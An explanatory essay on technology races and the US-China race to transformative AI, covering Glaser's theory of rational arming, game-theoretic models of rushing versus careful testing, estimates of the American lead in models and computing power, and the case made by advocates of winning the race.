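# Technology races in history and the race to transformative AI

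## What a technology race is, and who is racing over AI

A technology race is a contest to develop a technology first or best, in which getting ahead of rivals brings large gains. The familiar examples come from the twentieth century. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared Germany would build it first. The United States and the Soviet Union then competed over nuclear weapons for four decades, and over spaceflight from the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 until American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. Researchers, company heads and politicians now describe the development of artificial intelligence as a race too.

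The competitors do not all have the same goal. The broadest goal is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires AGI to match the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. None of these goals is as clearly defined as landing a person on the Moon, so competitors may disagree about whether anyone has won.

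### Races, arms races and markets

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, defines a technology race by its "large gains from relative advantage". Quieter submarines, for example, help a country only if rival navies cannot hear them, whereas a larger wheat harvest feeds its people whatever its neighbours grow. When gains depend on relative position, competitors will give up other things they value to improve theirs. Dafoe's examples include safety, transparency, accountability and democracy. He worries most about safety before deployment. Avoiding disaster with very powerful AI may depend largely on how careful its developers are at that stage, and the large gains from moving first push them to be less careful than they should be.

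The EA Forum, a discussion site, defines a technology race more narrowly, as a competition between rival teams to be the first to develop a powerful technology. This definition fits the atomic bomb, but it fits AI less well, because AI has so far looked like a contest in which rivals overtake each other every few months and the gains go to whoever is ahead at the time.

In an arms race, states build up weapons in response to each other. Only some technology races are arms races. The race to the Moon, for example, was not a race to build weapons, although both sides' early space rockets came out of missile programmes. Once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, much of their arms race consisted of building more weapons of existing types rather than developing new ones.

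Ordinary market competition differs from a race mainly in degree. The second-best bakery in town still makes a living. A patent race is closer to a pure race, since only one inventor gets the patent. Where AI companies fall on this scale depends on how profits are divided among them. Dafoe saw reasons to expect a few firms to take most of the profits: a good system attracts customers, their data improves the system, and serving one more customer costs little once a firm has paid for development. Some evidence from 2026 points the other way. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quoted an investor who expects open models, which anyone can download and run, to eventually handle 95% of business queries. Mozilla's chief technology officer told the outlet that cheaper models do well enough on many routine tasks, at as little as a fiftieth of the cost. If they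 are right, the third-place company can still earn good profits, and calling the contest a race depends on the belief that the leader will eventually gain a permanent lead.

A government can also end up in a race it did not want. Dafoe recounts that American intelligence knew of Soviet progress before Sputnik. The Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that the satellite mattered little. Within months, the public reaction had redirected American technology policy anyway, and Congress had set up ARPA, the military research agency that later became DARPA.

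### Why rivals who prefer restraint may still race

A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 fell short of this, since the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe. Some people think AI could be different because AI that does AI research helps to build a better successor, which does the research faster still. A lead of months at the start of this loop might therefore be worth years by the time a rival enters it. Rendall and colleagues write that a state might then find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and that other writers expect spies to make any advantage short-lived.

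States can end up competing even when none wants to dominate. In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes others less secure, so they respond. For example, a country might build a missile shield because it fears attack. Its neighbour notices that the shield would also let the country strike first and survive retaliation, so it builds more missiles. The first country then faces a larger arsenal than before. AI probably makes this worse. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and two states may reach different conclusions about which is ahead.

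Game theory can model the choice each rival faces. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each test their systems carefully or rush. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by defecting (here, rushing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual rushing. In this illustration, 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B tests carefully | B rushes |
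|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for care and 4 for rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 for care and 2 for rushing. A does better by rushing either way, and so does B, so both rush and get 2, though both would get 3 if they were both careful.

Now suppose that rushing is so dangerous that even a side that would win by rushing alone would prefer that both sides take care. Mutual care is then worth 4 to each, and rushing alone only 3. Swapping those two numbers turns the game into a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too. A's best choice now depends on *p*, the probability that B will be careful. A's average payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from rushing, so care is better whenever *p* is above one half. A needs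 to be surer of B when losing would be worse. If A's payoff from being careful while B rushes is −5 instead of 1 (because losing means conquest, say, rather than lost sales), care is better only when *p* is above 87.5%.

An inspector who could prove that B was being careful would solve the trust dilemma. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, A would still rush despite that proof, because A does better by rushing against a careful rival. Solving that game also requires a penalty for rushing.

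The strength of the temptation depends on the safety-performance trade-off, which is how much speed or capability a developer gives up for each gain in safety. A developer that spends two months looking for flaws before release gives up two months of its lead. If the first month turns up most of the flaws, the second uses up just as much of the lead for a smaller gain in safety. Sometimes a developer may give up almost nothing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might have lost it no time.

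### Two contests under one name

"The AI race" can mean a race among companies or one between countries. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes a race among around five companies ("perhaps just two", and at most a dozen) from one between the United States and China, and calls both barely controlled. The distinction matters a good deal for the games just described, because the US government could in principle make all the leading American companies slow down together, while no government has authority over both the United States and China.

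The contests also affect each other. Ferguson recounts that in May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have let developers voluntarily submit advanced models for federal review before release. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, and he signed a weaker version on 2 June. The rivalry between countries thus led to looser rules for competing companies. Ferguson thinks that easing the rivalry between the superpowers would, in turn, take pressure off the firms.

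### Who leads, and by how much

Anthropic had the strongest publicly available model at the start of December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists its Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 368, on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Leads can be small. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points on a separate index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such rankings cover only released models, and a company may have a better one in-house.

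The gap between the countries is harder to measure. Most estimates compare closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison roughly approximates the national one. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached its score. As of 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until the next strong open release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China therefore leads by about three months among open models, and the lag behind the closed frontier does not only reflect Chinese weakness.

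That lag has not shrunk steadily. Raschka estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

Other measures mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at roughly four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. The most likely explanation is that developers have, on purpose or by accident, trained on material close to the public questions. If so, public tests understate the gap.

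Expert judgements vary about as widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Nathan Lambert wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that the gap, which people had put at six to nine months, was now perhaps three to five. In November, Dan Wang still put the American laboratories six to nine months ahead in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Most of these estimates fall between three and nine months, and the lower end of that range relies on public tests.

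The American lead in computing power is far larger. Wang puts it at roughly seven to one and Parrack at about nine to one. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) compare the two countries' main chip designers. They find that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one has less computing power.

Two data centres illustrate the difference. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much heat these could remove, and so how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had the computing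 power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Huawei site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

A national total of computing power overstates what any one American company can use, since several companies share it. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, but that its research is perhaps only 1.9 times as fast, because research speed does not rise in proportion to computing power. He adds that the lead in models is close to illusory as long as a foreign state could steal a model's weights and catch up overnight.

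### Where the views part

People can accept all these figures and still disagree about what to do. Some want the United States to press its advantage and win. Others think racing is self-defeating because the winner may lose control of what it has built. A third group doubts that China is running the same race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress.

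The work of two scholars of earlier races is useful here. Charles Glaser, an American political scientist, has worked out when an arms buildup is a state's best available policy, which he calls rational arming, and when it is not, which he calls suboptimal. Readers can use his theory to ask whether a state should race without assuming that racing is always foolish or always forced. Asif Siddiqi, a historian, has reconstructed the history of the Soviet space programme, largely from Russian sources that became available around the end of the Cold War. He follows engineers and officials under pressure to be first, in a programme that put the first person into space and then lost the race to the Moon.

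Much of the dispute is about when competition makes rivals cut back on safety and whether a clear lead helps. Dafoe thought it plausible that a race grows more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but he pointed to an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the rivals are far apart. Beliefs also matter if the contest is a trust dilemma, because persuading each side that the other is racing may be enough to make both race.

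## Glaser's test of when a state should race

Researchers have mostly asked whether arms races cause wars. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asked whether building up arms is the best way for a state to stay secure and protect its other vital interests. If it is, the buildup is rational, and the state should go ahead even at some risk of provoking a war, because every other policy is worse. A war that follows should be blamed on the state's circumstances, not on the race. If the state had a better policy, the buildup is suboptimal and leaves it less secure than it could have been. Glaser thinks only suboptimal races make war unnecessarily likely.

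Suppose a country has a well-armed neighbour that has twice demanded a border province. If the country arms, the neighbour may attack before the new forces are ready. If it doesn't, the neighbour will probably take the province and may later try to take more. Arming could then be right even though it might provoke a war. But if the neighbour had armed only because it feared an attack, an offer to keep tanks away from the border might have been enough to reassure it, and the same buildup would be a mistake.

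Glaser's test assesses a state's decision to race by what its government could know at the time, so a rational buildup can still end in defeat. The test is also applied from one state's point of view. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, rushing is rational for each side. A race can therefore leave both states worse off than an enforceable agreement would, even if every buildup in it is rational.

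### What the answer depends on

Glaser set out the fuller theory in his 2010 book, *Rational Theory of International Politics*, and summarised it in 2011 in GW Research, a George Washington University magazine. The theory assumes that no authority stands above states to enforce agreements and that each state acts as a single rational decision-maker. Glaser admits that the rationality assumption is inaccurate, but he uses it to work out what a state should do given its surroundings.

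Whether a state should race depends partly on what it wants. A security seeker wants only to keep what it has, while a state that Glaser calls greedy wants more. A greedy state might gain from a race that a security seeker should stay out of.

Relative power matters too, because a richer state can outbuild a poorer one. But Glaser calls it "a grave mistake" to consider only power, since defending is often easier than attacking. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a country spends $10 billion on its border defences and an attacker would need to spend $30 billion to break through, the ratio is three, and the country can be safe while spending well under half as much as its rival.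 Oceans raise the ratio, and so do nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and strike back.

Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models how this balance affects the size of a race. Two identical states decide in each period whether to build one unit of arms, and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender, so a higher *m* makes defence easier. If conquest is valuable enough and the states are patient, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. When each has *a* units, that means *a* + 1 < *ma*, or *a* > 1/(*m* − 1). With the same aims in every case, the states stop after one unit each if *m* is 3, after three if it is 1.5, and after eleven if it is 1.1. If *m* is exactly 1, they never stop.

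Secrecy has a similar effect in the model. If a state could add two units before its rival noticed, the condition would become *a* + 2 < *ma*, and with *m* at 1.5 the states would stop at five units each instead of three.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that states are not always worse off when attacking gets easier, contrary to the usual view. In their model, a larger army helps most when attackers and defenders are evenly matched, so states spend the most on arms then. When attacking is very easy, being the attacker matters more than having the larger army. Wars are then more likely, but shorter and less destructive. States do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when the balance is somewhere in the middle.

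It also matters whether a rival can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. This idea comes from Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, on which Glaser builds. A minefield cannot be used to invade, but a tank division can defend a border or cross it. A state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours when the two kinds of force look different, so the security dilemma is worse when they look alike.

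The last variable is what each side knows about the other's motives. Glaser thinks disagreements about an adversary's motives explain some of the deepest divides in American foreign policy. Cold War hawks and doves could have agreed on the number of Soviet missiles and still disagreed about how to respond. Hawks believed that the Soviet Union wanted to expand and favoured a military buildup to deter it, while doves believed that it was mostly frightened and favoured policies that would reassure it.

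### The buildups Glaser judged

Thomas Pankratz reviewed Glaser's 2004 article, *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, for the Austrian defence ministry (BMLV). He lists its cases as the German navy from 1898 to the First World War, the German army from 1912 to 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War. Pankratz reports that Glaser found nearly all the states had armed against their own security interests, and calls this surprising.

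In his 2011 summary, Glaser calls three decisions flawed: Germany's naval race with Britain, Japan's naval competition with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to build missiles with multiple warheads, known as MIRVs, from the 1970s. He concludes that each decision made the state less secure and that it had better options. This shorter list omits the German army's expansion and the American navy's interwar building.

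The variables help explain these verdicts. Britain imported much of its food by sea, so it had to treat a large German fleet as a threat whatever Germany's intentions. Britain outbuilt Germany and settled its own quarrels with France and Russia, the two powers Germany most feared on land. Japan challenged the United States, which had a far larger industrial economy, even though the width of the Pacific made Japan hard to attack.

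MIRVs shifted the balance towards attack. Suppose each superpower has 1,000 missiles in silos, with one warhead each. An attacker must fire its whole force to aim a warhead at every enemy silo. With three warheads on each missile, it needs only 334 missiles and keeps 666 in reserve. The Soviet Union soon had MIRVs too, which made striking first more tempting for both sides. Glaser (1992) notes in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that the Soviets saw American MIRVs as an increased threat.

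These cases are weak evidence that most races are mistakes. They are famous races, and two of the three on Glaser's shorter list came before world wars. A buildup that quietly deterred an attack is much less likely to become a case study. Each verdict also depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Glaser's notes from 1992 cite Scott Sagan among scholars who think Germany had strong strategic reasons for its policies before 1914.

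### Why races and wars go together

Even if arms races often come before wars, that would not show that they cause wars, because states arm when they are already in danger.

Imagine 100 countries. Fifty have dangerous neighbours, and each of these faces a 50% chance of war if it does not arm and a 30% chance if it does. The other fifty have peaceful neighbours and a 2% chance of war. Only the countries with dangerous neighbours arm. On average, 15 of them go to war, compared with 25 if they had not armed, so arming prevents ten wars. But only one of the unarmed countries goes to war, so a researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that arming makes war fifteen times as likely.

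If the fifty safe countries also arm, they frighten their neighbours and raise the chance of war to 10%, so five of them go to war instead of one. Glaser would blame racing for those four extra wars, but not for the 15 among the countries that were in danger.

Similarly, in Fearon's model, states need more arms to be safe from each other when attack is easy and they value conquest highly. This leads to large arms races in some cases, but it also makes states more likely to fight at the outset to avoid the cost of building so many arms.

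Similar races do not always end the same way. In the late 1880s, the continental European powers built up their armies in a race that at first resembled the one before 1914 but ended in a fairly stable balance. 1914-1918-online's *Arms race prior to 1914, armament policy* (2014) takes the more traditional view that German fear of Russian armaments and British fear of the German navy contributed heavily to the First World War. Glaser could accept that the German navy contributed, since he thinks Germany should not have built it. Russia is a harder case because it had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and had good reason to rebuild. If rebuilding was its best policy, Glaser's approach would attribute Germany's alarm to the two countries' situation, even though the alarm helped to bring on the war.

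Whether a race has harmful effects of its own therefore depends on what caused it. Glaser holds that when a real threat makes arming the best option, the race has no consequences beyond those of the threat, but that a race adds to the danger when domestic interests have distorted a state's policy.

### Arming and restraint as signals

A buildup also gives a rival evidence about what a state wants. Before 1992, scholars mostly chose between two views of an adversary. In the deterrence model, the adversary is greedy and feels secure, so it takes concessions as weakness, while in the spiral model it is frightened, so threats make it more hostile. Glaser argued that both leave out states that are greedy and insecure at once. Such a state may try to exploit a weak rival but also fears a strong one, so neither toughness nor restraint alone is safe. In *Fear Factor* (2024), he wrote that the standard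 answer to a greedy state is deterrence, but that the answer to an insecure one "is not so simple".

How much a state can learn from a rival's buildup depends on how much more likely greedy states are to build up than security seekers. Suppose state A thinks there is a 50% chance that state B is greedy, and that 90% of greedy states in B's position would build up, compared with 60% of security seekers. If B builds up, A should raise its estimate only to 60%, because most security seekers would have done the same. If B holds back, A should lower its estimate to 20%. Restraint is stronger evidence here because only 10% of greedy states would hold back, compared with 40% of security seekers. If both kinds of state were equally likely to build up, A would learn nothing from B's choice.

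The type of weapon matters as well. In his 1992 article, Glaser separates offensive forces that a state needs for its defence from those it could do without. Ships that can land troops, for example, are easier to justify for a country that has promised to defend a distant ally. Even if a country without such a commitment builds them, Glaser warns, a rival should not be certain that it has aggressive aims. The country may want the ships as a bargaining chip in arms talks, or its navy may have won a budget fight.

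Restraint can also strengthen moderates in the other country. Glaser mentions Matthew Evangelista's argument that West Europeans who favoured purely defensive armies worked with Soviet civilian reformers, and that this influenced Mikhail Gorbachev's policy on conventional forces.

However, reassuring a rival can be dangerous. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can safely reveal its motives only when offensive and defensive forces look different and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. If defence is much easier, greedy and peaceful states both buy defensive weapons, so a rival learns little from the purchases and only large concessions will convince it. But a state with strong defences also has less need to know what its rival wants, so this difficulty matters most where attack is easy.

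### Objections to the test

Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, does not believe that states can meaningfully signal their intentions. Sebastian Rosato went further in an article, calling the intentions of great powers inscrutable. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*. In his 2011 summary, Glaser had already answered that being uncertain is different from knowing nothing. The United States worries much more about the prospect of a nuclear Iran than about Britain's existing nuclear arsenal, and he thinks it is right to. The example shows that governments can sometimes judge motives, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so by watching weapons programmes, since Americans trust Britain mainly because of a long alliance and a similar political system.

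Mearsheimer also thinks the offence-defence balance is not a useful concept. Critics complain that scholars have never agreed on a definition and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann offered their ratio in response. Even with a good definition, leaders can badly misjudge the balance. Bressler and colleagues list wars that attackers expected to win quickly but that lasted for years, including Japan's invasion of China in 1937 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. A government that overestimates the advantage of attacking will also overestimate its need to race.

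Domestic politics can also drive arms buildups. Armed services want budgets, arms makers want contracts, and politicians want to look strong. According to a history that Glaser cites, American supporters of MIRVs exaggerated the Soviet Union's progress in developing its own MIRVs. Glaser's theory concerns what states should do, and domestic interests are his main explanation for why they so often do something else. On this view, a buildup driven by those interests does not refute the theory.

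Mearsheimer replies that this makes the theory much less useful. If reckless states are common, the first government to follow Glaser's advice cannot count on deterring them, because they may start wars they are likely to lose. Mearsheimer argues that such a government would be safest with far more power than any other state, and that it should seriously consider attacking a rising rival before that rival grows too strong. He quotes Glaser's statement that the theory prescribes a strategy for a state "facing a rational adversary".

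This objection is hard to answer fully. A government can treat the chance that its rival is reckless as part of what it knows about the rival, and then apply the test as before. But in a world of reckless states, many more buildups would pass the test. Mearsheimer concedes, though, that arming heavily against reckless rivals, as he advises, may make them feel more threatened and respond more aggressively.

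### Applying the test to AI

Glaser developed these ideas for armies, fleets and missiles, so applying them to AI takes some extrapolation. In GW Research, he was fairly hopeful about the United States and China. He thought the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons gave both countries a large defensive advantage, so each could protect its vital interests as China rose. He considered Taiwan the most dangerous dispute. It is unclear how much AI changes this assessment.

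The United States has a large lead in computing power, so it is well placed to race if relative power is all that matters. China's position is a little like Japan's in the 1930s. But that lead also means that the United States could slow down somewhat and stay ahead, provided that China could not steal its models. Relative power is therefore a better guide to who would win a race than to whether a state should race.

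The balance of offence and defence matters more, and it depends on the kind of AI. Oceans don't protect a country from cyberattacks, for example. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) presents a simple model of attacks that use undiscovered software flaws, in which rising investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. If AI makes flaws easier for everyone to find, it might have the same effect as more investment, and an early period of danger might give way to a safer one. A government that expected this would want to repair its own software quickly, whether or not it was ahead of China.

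The threat of nuclear retaliation would still deter an invasion unless AI could prevent that retaliation. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether AGI will fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. If AGI mainly spreads those capabilities, a lead over China would give the United States little protection against the new attackers. If a superintelligence could find submarines and mobile missiles, as Rendall and colleagues think possible, the loser of the race could also lose its nuclear deterrent, and the case for racing would be much stronger.

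Offensive AI is very hard to tell from defensive AI. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing*, a 2026 University of Chicago thesis, describes the competition as mainly a "latent" arms race, over chips, computing power and talent more than deployed weapons. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the computers inside are for. This difficulty makes the security dilemma severe by Glaser's reasoning and reassurance risky by Montgomery's. Secrecy makes the problem worse, as it does in Fearon's model. Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, lists tighter secrecy among the effects of a world where attack is easy, so believing that AI favours attackers could itself make it harder for each country to see what the other is building. A government could still make some defensive uses visible, for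 example by publishing repairs for the flaws its models find.

Americans disagree about China's motives. NIPP (2026), a hawkish think tank, treats China as a revisionist power and criticises recent government strategies for not describing it as one. It objects in particular to the 2026 National Defense Strategy, which states that a "decent peace" acceptable to China is possible. At least one steady source of information exists: according to Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, American and Chinese experts have met since October 2019 for unofficial talks on AI and national security. China's motives are a separate question from whether it is racing, and a government can misjudge either.

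The test compares racing with the alternatives a state actually has. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an American-Chinese agreement on AI arms control. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, calls military AI a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right and no agreement is possible, each country's buildup passes the test. Superintelligence may be different because, unlike a battleship, it could endanger the country that builds it. That danger would count against racing and could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

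Together, the variables give a security-seeking United States good reason to keep up in military and cyber uses of AI, but much less reason to make large sacrifices for a big lead while its nuclear deterrent remains safe. An all-out race to superintelligence would pass the test only if a rival that got there first could overcome that deterrent and the United States could control the superintelligence it built.

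Glaser's test does not fit companies well. In a review for BMLV, Pankratz objects that Glaser's analysis assumes great powers of similar strength and leaves open what smaller states and organisations should do. A company has no territory to defend, and it may race for profit even when its country has no need to race. Glaser would count this profit motive as a domestic interest, the kind that can push a state into a suboptimal race. Such interests also affect the information that governments rely on. Supporters of MIRVs had an interest in how advanced the Soviet Union seemed, and AI executives who estimate China's progress have an interest in how their governments respond.

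## The case for winning the race to transformative AI

Under Glaser's test, an all-out race to superintelligence makes sense only if the first state to build it could overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Many people who want the United States to win think the first state could do this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made their case most fully in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

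That November, a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) defines AGI strictly, as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the proposal, the government could sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defence supply system, so suppliers would fill these orders first.

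The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has the broader aim of "global dominance" in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). When the White House announced the plan in July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". A country could win in this sense by selling the most AI, without being the first to build superintelligence.

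The strongest statements of 2026 came in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still held that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, but it called for developers to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Within days, Rendall and colleagues report, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) agreed with Trump. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) argued that the real threat was that Americans would panic, slow down and lose to China. In June, Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks had warned against letting China get even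 a little ahead, according to *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026).

The argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build transformative AI whatever the United States does.
2. Whoever builds it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. It would be very bad if a hostile state, above all China, had that advantage.
4. If the United States holds back alone, it only hands over the lead.
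5. A country with a large lead can spend some of it on safety.

### Why holding back looks futile

Aschenbrenner expected China to make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood what AGI could do. He thought it could make enough chips with older manufacturing methods and steal whatever else it needed. He also thought it could outbuild the United States in electricity, because in a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, argued in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that Americans should expect China's progress to surprise them at any time. Analysts disagree about whether China intends to race.

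Part of Aschenbrenner's forecast now looks doubtful. He thought that electricity would limit the largest projects more than chips would, but Chinese developers are short of chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls on chips, thinks Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones because of loopholes in those controls and because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. If that is right, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, so a slowdown in American progress would leave Chinese developers less to copy and may delay transformative AI without preventing it.

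A treaty could in principle make restraint mutual, but Aschenbrenner calls this hope fanciful, using a comparison to nuclear weapons. The arms control of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built fifty more would have gained almost nothing. If both sides had disarmed completely, fifty warheads would have been decisive. He thinks an AI treaty would be as fragile as complete nuclear disarmament, because a state that broke it could gain an overwhelming lead within months.

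### Why the prize looks decisive

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of two or three years would then equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He compares this to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The two armies were similar in size, but in a 100-hour ground war the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

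However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a state that wins battles may still fail to achieve its aims. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, but failed to impose the governments it wanted. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter.

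Thiessen takes his answer from Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building them faster. But Brose thinks a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may never catch up.

Self-improvement does not by itself make a lag longer, though. If two countries follow the same path six months apart, the follower reaches every level of capability six months after the leader, however fast both are moving. But the gap in capability widens as progress speeds up. The follower has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, and one sixty-fourth if it doubles every month. For the lead to become permanent, the leader would have to use its temporary superiority to stop the follower, or keep moving faster because it has more computing power.

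It also matters whether progress is smooth. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), contrasts a world in which AI improves gradually as developers add resources with one in which it improves in sudden jumps. A small lead would be decisive only in the second. None of the senior national security experts interviewed for the paper was confident they could predict what would happen.

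Anthropic makes a more modest claim. It wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests that the contest has a finish line. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. This claim is easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's because such models already exist. It is a good reason to stay ahead, but a weaker one for accepting great risks to move faster.

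### What a hostile winner could do

Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner fears that a ruler with superintelligence could replace them with perfectly obedient machines and stay in power permanently. Beyond preferring American values, he says he wants societies to keep the ability to notice and correct their mistakes, because he does not know which values are right. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," and named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States.

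Amodei also called AI companies the next tier of risk. The point about obedient machines applies to an American president or company too, so this premise is as much a reason to stop anyone from holding such power as to get it first. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he replied that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week", which doesn't address whether anyone could control it.

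Aschenbrenner's answer to the problem of control depends on having a large lead. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to make its systems safer, while one only two months ahead would not dare to. Leaders might not use a lead this way, however. Once China could see that it was going to lose, he would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

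### Lessons from the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Advocates of winning take several lessons from earlier races. Kuiken told Axios that the government reached its goal in both the Manhattan Project and Apollo through contracts with industry, and he wants it to do the same for AGI. The White House treats the space race as proof that the United States can win such contests. Aschenbrenner is more interested in what came after the atomic bomb, when the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on the spread of weapons. He describes this as the only path that has worked.

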